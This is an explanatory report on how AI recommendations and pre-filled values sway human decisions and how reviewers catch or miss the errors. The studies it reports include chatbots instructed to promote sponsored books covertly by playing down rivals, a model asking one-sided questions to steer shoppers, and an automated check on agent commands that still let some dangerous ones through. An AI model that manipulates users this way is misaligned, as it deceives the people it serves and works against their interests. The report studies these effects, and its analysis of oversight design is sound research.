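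The models gave caveats or warnings about the other books 55 points more often than about the sponsored ones, and described the other books flatly 42 points more often. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where either gap was larger. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models influenced people more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book.

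Their data support this only in part. Almost every conversation included praise for the sponsored books, so there were few without it to compare. The researchers also did not assign the techniques at random. A model might have added more caveats when a reader was already hesitating about the alternatives, in which case the hesitation could explain both the caveats and the choice.

If much of an AI's influence comes from playing down the alternatives, a reviewer who checks only the recommended option will miss it. In the payroll example, everything the system wrote about Carl was true. The manager would have had to open Bianca's file to find out what the system had left out about her.

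Instructing the model to hide the persuasion made its descriptions of sponsored and other books more even. The difference in flat descriptions fell from 42 to 8 points, and sponsored books got only 29 extra words. This made the promotion harder to notice, but it also reduced the share of sponsored choices by about 20 points. People still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have without any promotion.

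### Who noticed, and what they did when they found out

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. It is low mainly because most participants noticed no promotion and so scored zero. In the group with open persuasion, those who reported promotion had an average accuracy of 80%.

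Some people who reported noticing promotion were probably guessing. In the search group, 11.7% said they had noticed it, but they identified the sponsored books only slightly better than chance. The share who noticed hidden persuasion, 14.6%, was not significantly higher than 11.7%.

The score of 35.1% for labelled books is surprisingly low, given that the label was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but did not take it into account when they judged the chatbot's advice. The wording of the question may also have lowered the score, because it asked about bias or steering, and some people might not consider an openly labelled promotion to be either.

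Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. The researchers later told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again.

| | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning about the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
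| Chat with hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The first column shows no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot really convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with it should have been quicker to take the money. But about two thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to a book, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. If most people cared little about which book they got, they had little reason to resist a recommendation. The 61.2% may therefore overstate how often a chatbot could redirect people who are spending their own money on something they need.

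The drop of about five points after the researchers revealed the promotion looks small partly because only people who had kept their book could give it up. In the group with open persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept the book switched to the dollar, or about one in six, compared with 10 of about 133 in the search group, or about one in 13. People seem to have minded persuasion by a chatbot more than a high position in search results. Most of those who had kept a book still wanted it, and a few people switched from the dollar to the book.

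### Recommended job candidates

A recommendation can also affect people other than the one who accepts it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans to screen job applicants and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the résumés belonged to White men and two to men who were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four applicants were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him.

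Participants first chose without AI, then saw recommendations that the researchers had written to simulate an AI system. One set was balanced and recommended one man from each group. Another was moderately biased, with the rate of bias based on how three real language models had ranked résumés. A third was severely biased and recommended both men from one group and nobody from the other. Participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, so they always picked more from one group. The table shows how often that was the White group.

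| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White men | 75% | 70% |
| Only White men | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between choices without AI and choices with balanced recommendations. Participants followed the severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. If x is the choices made without AI, these recommendations have a weight of about 0.8 for high-status jobs and 0.7 for low-status ones, similar to the weight of GPT-4's suggested labels. The recommendations shifted choices both toward and away from White candidates, so participants were not simply using the AI as an excuse to act on a preference for White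 candidates.

A low opinion of the AI's recommendations did not reliably protect people from their influence either. Participants who considered the recommendations poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to favour White men for a high-status job when the AI recommended only men from the other group. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of ratings participants gave after deciding.

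The high weights partly reflect how evenly matched the candidates were. When four people are equally qualified and a reviewer can choose only three, a recommendation is a convenient way to break the tie. Nobody who used it made a clearly wrong choice, unlike someone who accepts a false emissions figure. The experiment doesn't show how often people would choose a worse candidate because the AI recommended them, since the AI never recommended the unqualified one.

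The harm appears only over many decisions, if ties keep going to the same group. Each participant saw one severely biased list and one moderately biased list, so she had little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who works with the same system for months has a better chance, but only if she compares the lists with one another.

### Taking a bias test first

About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test uses differences in how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories as a measure of unconscious associations, here between race and social status. The University of Washington, where most of the team works, reported that bias dropped by 13% when people took the test first.

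The paper's evidence for this is weaker than that suggests. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black or Hispanic men was about 13% higher among people who took the test first. The preference for Asian men changed in low-status jobs instead, where it was about 13% lower. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

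The test also may not have made people resist the AI more. The significant result covers choices in all conditions, including those without recommendations. If the test makes people favour Black and Hispanic men for high-status jobs in general, it would counteract an AI biased towards White men but add to the effect of one biased the other way. Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their choices, so taking it may simply have reminded them about stereotypes.

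### How close this is to real recruitment

Wilson and colleagues recruited participants from an online research platform and paid them $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Participants most often reported "a small amount" of experience hiring or managing employees. Hiring experience did not help explain their choices, but this is weak evidence about people who screen applicants every day, because the sample probably contained few of them.

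ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers added names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, to indicate race. This gave them similarly qualified candidates, who would be almost impossible to find among real applicants. Caliskan, the senior researcher, told the university that real hiring data is nearly impossible to get because of privacy concerns.

Professional recruiters could be harder to influence because they know the job and may have to defend their choices. They could also be easier to influence if they have less than a minute per résumé or have learned to rely on a tool that is usually right. The four-minute limit was meant to reproduce the time pressure of real screening. Wilson and colleagues recommend further studies with experienced recruiters.

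### Questions asked before the list

In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) used a computer simulation to vary what a system asks people before it recommends a product, which the book and hiring experiments did not do. A language model asks a simulated shopper one question about what matters to her. A separate recommender sees the products, the question and the answer, but doesn't know which product is sponsored. Even a completely neutral recommender can still favour the sponsor's product if the question was one-sided.

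One of Li's examples has two pairs of headphones, with each quality scored out of ten.

| | Comfort | Battery life | A third quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 4 | 6 | 9 | 103 |
| Headphones B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 114 |

Suppose two shoppers answer the model's question, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The first gives 68% of the weight in her decision to the third quality, 22% to comfort and 10% to battery life. The second gives 68% to comfort, 22% to the third quality and 10% to battery life. The question doesn't mention the third quality, so both answer comfort, and the recommender, with the same information about each, recommends B to both. Li's scoring combines the weighted qualities and subtracts a little for the higher price. By that scoring, B is better for the second shopper (0.80, against 0.53 for A), but A would have been better for the first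 (0.76, against 0.53 for B).

Li ran 40 test cases with three kinds of question. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When Li told the model that the platform would profit from one product but instructed it to remain helpful, the share was still 40%. When Li instructed it to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70%. Compared with the neutral questions, these questions gave the simulated shopper a worse product in 12 cases and a better one in none.

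An AI judge then checked 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions. It found the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20, although another choice would have been clearly better for her in five. A reviewer who checks only whether a recommendation follows from the answers would also approve those five. The judge caught the problem when it was asked whether the question covered the important differences between the products.

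The simulation shows that the method can work, but not how people would respond. Li invented the shoppers' preferences and the value they got from each product, and all the test products followed the same simple pattern. The simulated shopper could only answer the question, while a person might reply that she cares more about sound, ask to see other headphones or leave. A person might also be easier to influence, because Li's shoppers had fixed preferences, whereas a question about comfort could make comfort seem more important to her, much as the first question in query theory affects which reasons come to mind.

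The effect appeared only when the model had direct instructions to leave out the rival's strength, and Li says the results don't establish what shopping assistants on existing platforms do.

### What shoppers do after an AI answer

An assistant that names one product out of thousands has made a selection before the shopper compares anything. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, studied what people do next. The data came from panel members who agreed to share records of their conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini and of their later visits to twenty large online retailers. The main results cover July to October 2026 and include only people who had not visited the store in the previous week.

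After an AI assistant named a specific product at a store, shoppers visited that product's page within a day 2.07% of the time, up from 0.02% in comparable earlier weeks. Most recommendations therefore led to no visit within a day, but on 44% of the days when shoppers opened any product page at the store, they viewed a product the assistant had named to them. When Iannelli and Ai substituted an answer that someone else had received to a similar request, that share fell to 1.5%.

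This is strong evidence that people look at what the assistant names, but less clear evidence that the assistant changed what they wanted. Someone who asks for a light running watch with long battery life might have found the same watch through an ordinary search. The substituted answers matched the store and product category, but not every detail of the request. Shoppers had named only 8% of the matched products before the assistant did.

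Shoppers also kept comparing products, viewing two or more in 31% of these visits, compared with 26% of their other visits. The data cover visits rather than purchases, so they don't show whether people bought the named product or one they found afterwards. Iannelli and Ai work for a vendor, Scrunch AI, and do not disclose how many people were in the panel.

The stores could see very little of this. Of the visits that followed an answer recommending a product or the store itself, 89% showed no sign of a link from the assistant, and 54% came after a web search. A store's records would attribute most of those search visits to the search engine, even when the shopper had typed in a product name that the assistant gave her. To find out how much the assistant changes people's choices, Iannelli and Ai propose randomly varying which of several suitable products it names. Recording purchases as well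 as visits would show whether the assistant's choice of product still mattered after shoppers had seen the alternatives.

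## What a human review catches, and which designs improve it

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 replies to patients, and 4% of them contain a serious error. A clinician reviews every draft and catches 60% of the errors. She corrects 24 of the 40 faulty drafts, and the other 16 go to patients uncorrected. In general, if a share e of the drafts is wrong and the reviewer catches a share p of those, a share e(1 − p) of all drafts is still wrong after the review.

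Whether 16 errors is a good result depends on how many she would make without the drafts. If 3% of the replies she writes from scratch contain a serious error, she would send 30, so the drafts nearly halve the number. If only 1% do, she would send 10, and the drafts add six. The drafts make no difference to the number of errors when e(1 − p) equals her own error rate h, which means p = 1 − h/e. A catch rate of 60% is above the 25% this requires in the first case but below the 75% it requires in the second.

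Reviewers also introduce errors into correct drafts. If the clinician does this to 2% of the 960 correct drafts, she adds about 19 errors, more than the 16 she missed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice had been right in about two thirds of those. A design that makes people reject more advice, whether right or wrong, can therefore add more errors than it prevents.

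Reviewers can catch a larger share of errors and still reach a less accurate result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied mammograms that a second radiologist read after a first opinion from a person or an AI. The second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%).

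### Errors that the person and the AI share

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats a person and an AI as two checks that both have to fail before a hazard gets through. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. This calculation holds only if their errors are largely unrelated. Suppose a clean report from the AI makes the person less careful, and she misses half of the hazards the AI missed. Then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, get through, the same share as if she had worked alone.

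Experiments with radiologists suggest that wrong AI suggestions make reviewers less accurate, especially those with less experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a simulated AI. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

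*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared readings of brain scans with and without AI. For scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

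A better AI system lowers e, but it can also lower p. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists who study visual search call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), researchers slipped known cancer cases into the daily work of a breast-screening practice. No radiologist reported noticing the insertions, and the practice missed more cancers than its radiologists did in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

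The effect also appears when people check a machine's output. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), participants looked for a target letter in images on which a simulated model had drawn boxes. As the model became more accurate, participants did better overall but made more mistakes when it boxed the wrong letter.

Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 drafted replies, of which 4% are faulty, and catches 60% of the faulty ones, so 16 go out. A new model reduces the faulty share to 3%, but the clinician, who now sees fewer errors, catches only 45% of them. Of the 30 faulty drafts, 16 or 17 still go out, so her patients gain nothing. A large enough improvement would outweigh any loss of attention. If only 1% of drafts were faulty, 10 would go out even if she caught none.

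Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgments reduced misses in almost every condition. The exception was a condition in which 10% of cases were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If five people each independently miss a target 55% of the time, a majority of them will miss it 59% of the time.

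### An empty field

An empty field, or a list with nothing selected, gives a person no wrong value to accept, but it also gives her no help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured both effects with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

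For the meals the AI got wrong, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI and 8% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately. But across all meals, they were right 42% of the time without AI and 56% with it, because the task was hard and the AI was usually right. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, they would do better with an empty field only if the AI was wrong in more than about 44% of meals. The threshold would be much lower for a taxpayer who has her invoices and can add them up correctly herself.

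The researchers also tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Participants had to request the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. With these steps, people were right on 27% of the meals the AI got wrong and 57% overall. The three steps did not differ significantly. The more people trusted the AI, the more often they followed its wrong ingredient choices.

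### The person's own judgment first

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion gives a reviewer something to compare it with. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's verdicts.

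Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported the flagged findings in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. Accuracy differed little between the two groups (91% and 90%), and the AI alone reached 94%. For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, those who saw the AI from the start were more accurate where it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate where it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are too small and uncertain to rely on, but taken at face value, they imply that answering first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of such findings.

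Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. They may have anchored on their own answers. Every answer on the form also started as "no", so a provisional "no" could be either a judgment or a field the radiologist had not touched. Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

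A newer trial gives more reason to doubt that the person should always go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Doctors scored 85% when they read the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. Before consulting the AI, the doctors who gave their own analysis first scored 75% with conventional resources alone, but a second look at the case may explain some of their later improvement.

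The order affected the AI as well. In a sample of cases where it received the doctor's answers first, its analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. Seeing the doctor's answers first makes the AI's analysis less useful as a second opinion. Software could have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers, and show the doctor that analysis only after she has answered. The trial can't show which order catches more AI errors, because the researchers didn't plant any and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors.

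On a tax return, this design would ask the taxpayer for her total before showing her the office's figure of 3,000. If she typed 4,000, the form could point out the difference. She would lose most of the time that pre-filling saves, so the design suits a few important fields better than a whole return.

### A written reason for each decision

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people judge suggestions better if they have to explain their decisions. Students in an American data science course wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each. Four of the eight were deliberately flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure that doesn't suit a proposal. The students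 then chose which revisions the model should make.

One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, but this difference was not significant. Requiring reasons therefore helped students catch more flawed suggestions without making them reject more sound ones.

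A third group of 62 students first chose whether to accept all the suggestions, reject them all or pick some, as in many commercial tools. Of these students, 32% accepted all eight suggestions, nearly the same share as among students who had to click on each one (31%). Among those who had to write reasons, 16% accepted all eight, although the statistical evidence for that drop is borderline.

Many of the students' reasons were superficial. They accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and some gave the same few words for every one. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 rejected it solely because it didn't fit their argument, so they might well have accepted an invented theory that fit.

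The experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, although general suspicion should have made them accept fewer of the sound ones too. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally encounter, and the exercise was ungraded. Tao and colleagues did not assess whether the revised proposals were better.

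More specific questions might produce better reasons, but it isn't clear which questions to ask. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Those who first answered questions about a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered what would happen if a step changed, but not significantly fewer than those who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions questions were associated with lower accuracy than no questions.

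### Why extra clicks can protect a wrong value

An added step can help or harm, depending on which choice it makes harder. Suppose a taxpayer thinks there is a 30% chance that a pre-filled figure is wrong, and leaving an error would cost her $20. Correcting the figure is worth $6 to her on average. If she would pay $4 to avoid the effort of finding and typing the right one, she will make the correction. The table shows what happens if the form adds a step that she would pay another $3 to avoid.

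| Where the form adds the step | Extra cost of correcting, compared with keeping | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Only when she changes the figure | $7 | Keeps it |
| Whether she changes or keeps it | $4 | Corrects it |
| Only when she keeps the figure | $1 | Corrects it |

The lock on the British tax form and the need to type corrections in the emissions task both made it harder to change a value, and people left more errors uncorrected. If a form adds a step only for keeping a value, some people will change correct figures to avoid that step.

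Separate clicks didn't reduce wholesale acceptance among the students, although by the same reasoning they should have, since students could no longer accept all eight suggestions at once. This is probably because clicking was never most of the work. Judging eight suggestions takes minutes, and a student can skip that just as easily with eight clicks as with one. It is harder to write a reason for accepting a suggestion without having read it.

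### The source beside the value

Showing where a value came from reduces the work of checking it. If the tax form showed which client had reported the 3,000, the taxpayer could see immediately that the second client was missing, though seeing a source could also tempt her to leave the figure alone.

Showing the source helps with some errors more than others. Workers in the emissions task had the company's table directly below the figure and still missed most of the errors of definition. The students' response to the invented theory suggests that a reference also helps little if the reader doesn't look it up. Ordinary software could instead copy the relevant passage from the document and display it on the screen, and it would have nothing to display if the AI had invented the source. None of these experiments compared the same values with and without their sources, so they don't show how much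 this design would help.

### Alerts about unusual entries

An alert directs attention to the values most likely to be wrong, as the triggered message on the tax form did. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose software flags 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones. If 40 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, it raises 32 justified alerts and 48 false ones. If only five are wrong, it raises four justified alerts and about 50 false ones, and a reviewer who dismisses them all will be right about 93% of them. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review of AI in clinical laboratories, warns of this problem with rare events such as contaminated samples.

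People may also assume a value is right because it has no alert. In the letter-search experiment, participants who overestimated the model's accuracy did much worse when it failed to mark a target. An organisation that introduces alerts should also measure how many errors people catch in values without alerts.

### Planted errors and audits

Planted errors show what share of errors reviewers catch. They can also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, though the evidence that they improve attention is limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that are rare, as "particularly stubborn". Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and enforced slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of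 frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and that these also increased false alarms.

Planting errors works better as a measurement. If a hospital plants 50 errors among 1,000 drafts and the clinician catches 30, her catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This may overstate her usual catch rate, because the hospital has more than doubled the number of faulty drafts. Before the replies go out, the hospital also has to remove any planted errors she missed.

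An audit of finished work avoids both problems but needs a large sample when errors are rare. If 16 of 1,000 approved replies contain an error and an auditor rechecks 100 at random, she has an 18% chance of finding no errors. She should reach her own answer before seeing the approved reply, which could anchor her as the draft may have anchored the clinician.

Audits can also give reviewers a reason to be careful if their pay depends on the results. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on AI, but static ones led people to pursue the reward at the expense of performance.

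### Fewer approvals per person

AI agents may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted.

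A test with a planted error gives clearer evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking for approval less often might help, but most people approved the command even early in a session.

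In August 2026, Anthropic made an alternative, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode sends each action to an automated check and usually asks the user only when the agent can't find a safer way to proceed. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People refused only six of the 116 it allowed, compared with about 16 expected if the two had made unrelated errors. Having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

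Anthropic published these results to explain a change to its own product, and did not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the same test. The testers also were not risking their own code. The programmer Simon Willison agrees on his blog that constant confirmation prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through.

### Comparing the designs

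The table compares the measured results. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison within each row is more reliable than any ranking of the rows.

| Design | Tested by | Result for wrong values | Result for right values, or for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | Buçinca and colleagues | 49% answered correctly, against 8% with an immediate suggestion | 42% of all answers correct, against 56% |
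| Forcing step before the suggestion | Buçinca and colleagues | 27% answered correctly, against 8% | 57% of all answers correct, against 56% |
| Own judgment first | Fogliato and colleagues | 66% answered correctly, against 62%, for findings with little dispute | 90% of all answers correct, against 91% |
| Separate click for each suggestion | Tao and colleagues | 31% of students accepted everything, against 32% | Not measured |
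| Written reason | Tao and colleagues | 41% accepted, against 65% | 86% of sound suggestions accepted, against 81% |
| Automated check instead of approvals | Anthropic | 89% blocked, against 14% | Not reported |

The extra time a design takes also matters more when errors are rare. Among students who did not simply accept everything, those who wrote reasons took a median of 297 seconds to decide, compared with 121 for those who only clicked. The difference is about 22 seconds per suggestion, or six hours for 1,000 suggestions. If half of the suggestions are flawed, as in the experiment, writing reasons prevents 120 errors, which takes about three extra minutes per error. If 4% are flawed and students catch the same share, it prevents about ten, which takes nearly 40 minutes per error. That much time may be worth spending to avoid a wrong drug dose, but not to improve a routine email.

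## When pre-filling is help, when it is manipulation, and who is responsible

Reviewers miss many errors in pre-filled values, so it matters who had a good reason to enter a value and who bears the consequences when it is wrong. People who design forms often defend their defaults by pointing out that they had to choose something.

### The argument that defaults are unavoidable

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, give the best-known version of this defence. Their example is a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could arrange the food to make customers better off, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or according to what she thinks they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would defend arranging the food at random or to make customers obese. They think that following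 what customers would choose on their own is often impossible, because customers may have no settled preference until they see the counter.

The argument has five steps:

1. Someone has to set a starting point.
2. The starting point affects what people choose, and they often have no earlier preference that it could follow.
3. Some influence is therefore unavoidable.
4. A starting point that makes people better off is preferable to a random or harmful one.
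5. People can still choose something else at little cost.

Sunstein and Thaler conclude that employers and governments may set the default they believe is best for people.

The first step is doubtful for forms, because a tax office can leave the income box empty and require the taxpayer to fill it in. Sunstein and Thaler reply that forcing people to choose is also a policy, and that many people would rather not choose. They cite research in which more employees joined a pension plan when they had to decide than when they had to opt in, though fewer than under automatic enrolment. So every form has some effect, even one with an empty box. But that doesn't mean every form needs a suggested answer, and an empty box can't pull anyone towards a particular figure such as 3,000.

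The second step fits pensions better than tax returns. An employee may have no firm view on whether to save 4% or 6% of her pay, but the taxpayer with two clients earned 4,000 whatever the tax office enters on the form. If it enters 3,000, it can't argue that she had no answer before she saw that figure.

Even if the first three steps are right, they don't justify a particular default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with Jones, who is on a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. The crowd doesn't excuse Jones. He would have a better defence if he had used the crush to steer a frail passenger towards a free seat, but only because he helped her, not because the car was full.

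Sunstein and Thaler want planners to weigh the costs and benefits of each possible default. A company that pre-selects its most profitable option and says it had to pre-select something has skipped that comparison.

The last step depends on people noticing the default. Sunstein and Thaler report that automatic enrolment raised initial membership of one pension plan from 49% to 86%. It also set the contribution at 3% of pay, and most employees kept that rate, although fewer than 1% of those hired earlier had chosen it. Employees could easily change the rate, but that did little for those who never thought about it.

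### What pre-filling does for people

The case for pre-filling therefore has to rest on its benefits, which can be large. A correct pre-filled figure saves the taxpayer from finding a document and copying a number. It also prevents mistakes, as it did in the British tax experiment.

Pre-filling can also get people money they would otherwise miss. In the simulation of 2019 returns, 11 million Americans who had not filed were due refunds averaging about $745. A blank return gave them full control over what they reported, but they received no refund because they did not file. In Finland, more people received the mortgage interest deduction once it was already on the form.

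Some pre-filled values are worth having even if nobody checks them. Suppose employers report 1% of salaries incorrectly, and 5% of taxpayers make a mistake when they copy their salary from a payslip. Among 1,000 returns, pre-filling would produce 10 wrong salaries if everyone accepted the figure unread, while blank boxes would produce 50. Requiring people to type their salary to protect their freedom of choice would take more of their time and make their returns less accurate.

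These benefits may be greatest for people who feel least able to decide for themselves. Sunstein and Thaler note that automatic enrolment had its largest effects on women and African Americans, and speculate that members of these groups had less confidence or experience in choosing savings plans. If they are right, the people who benefit most from good defaults are also the least likely to correct a bad one.

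### Three cases of possible manipulation

An influence can be manipulative even when it benefits the person influenced. People can object to a trick that was good for them, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, whatever its purpose. But philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and some doubt that any single definition is possible.

The main accounts differ on three cases: a tax office enters a taxpayer's correct salary, a tax office enters an estimate of a waiter's cash tips, and a shopping assistant recommends a sponsored product as though its advice were neutral.

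| What makes an influence manipulative | Correct salary | Estimated tips | Sponsored product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses deliberation | Yes, if she accepts it unread | Yes, if he accepts it unread | Not entirely, because the shopper weighs the reasons she is given |
| It is hidden | No | Only if the form presents the estimate as a record | Yes |
| It serves the setter at the person's expense | No | If the estimate is too high | Often |
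| The setter doesn't care whether it gives the person a good reason | No | Depends on how the office made the estimate | Yes |

The first account is either too narrow or too broad, depending on what bypassing deliberation means. If it means avoiding deliberation completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, almost nothing on a form counts as manipulation. If it includes any influence that works without much thought, a correct salary that the taxpayer accepts unread is manipulation, and so is much of what makes pre-filling useful.

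Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describe manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition distinguishes the salary from the secretly sponsored product. It also points to a practical step for the tax office, which could show what the tips figure is by adding a note that it is an average for local waiters.

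But disclosure may leave most of the influence in place. In the book experiment, people who saw a warning and labels still chose sponsored books more than half the time. A chatbot that plays down every rival product affects a shopper's reasoning in the same way with or without a label. A similar objection in the encyclopedia is that people easily notice nagging and guilt trips and still call them manipulative.

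The setter's interest alone can't settle whether a default is manipulative either. Every shop wants to sell its own goods, and a reader may enjoy a sponsored novel. Self-interested setters have a reason to mislead, so their defaults deserve more suspicion, but an official who misleads people for their own good is also manipulating them.

Michael Klenk's account handles these cases better. According to Klenk, a manipulator influences people to do something without caring whether the method shows them good reasons to do it. If a pre-filled salary is correct, the person filing the form has a good reason to report it. But a shopper has no reason to prefer a sponsored product that was chosen at random, and the assistant promotes it regardless of what she needs.

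To apply the account to the cash tips, we have to look at how the tax office arrived at its number. An office that uses the best data it has, labels the result as an estimate and makes it easy to change is giving the waiter evidence, even if the number is too high for him. If the office instead adds 10% because few waiters will correct it, it is relying on their inattention. The researchers who advised tax agencies to err on the side of overstating what people owe were concerned with revenue, but an agency that followed their advice would also be relying on inattention. Its conduct would also meet Claudia Mills's definition of manipulation, which is offering reasons one knows to be bad as if they were good.

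### Who pays for a wrong tax return

In tax law, the person who signs usually bears the risk of a wrong figure. American taxpayers sign their returns under penalties of perjury, and a figure's source doesn't change the tax they owe. If a taxpayer earned $4,000 but leaves a pre-filled figure of $3,000 unchanged, she owes another $220 at a 22% tax rate, plus interest. The general penalty for negligence is 20% of the underpaid tax, which would add $44.

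The source of a wrong figure can affect the penalty. US Treasury regulations treat reliance on a wrong wage statement or similar report as a sign of good faith, provided the taxpayer did not know or have reason to know that it was wrong. She has reason to know if the figure conflicts with what she knows about the payment. An employee who copies a slightly wrong salary from her employer's form therefore has a good defence, while a taxpayer who remembers a second client missing from the form does not. These rules deal with reports from employers, banks and clients, and it is less clear how they would apply to a number that an AI assistant inferred from a bank statement.

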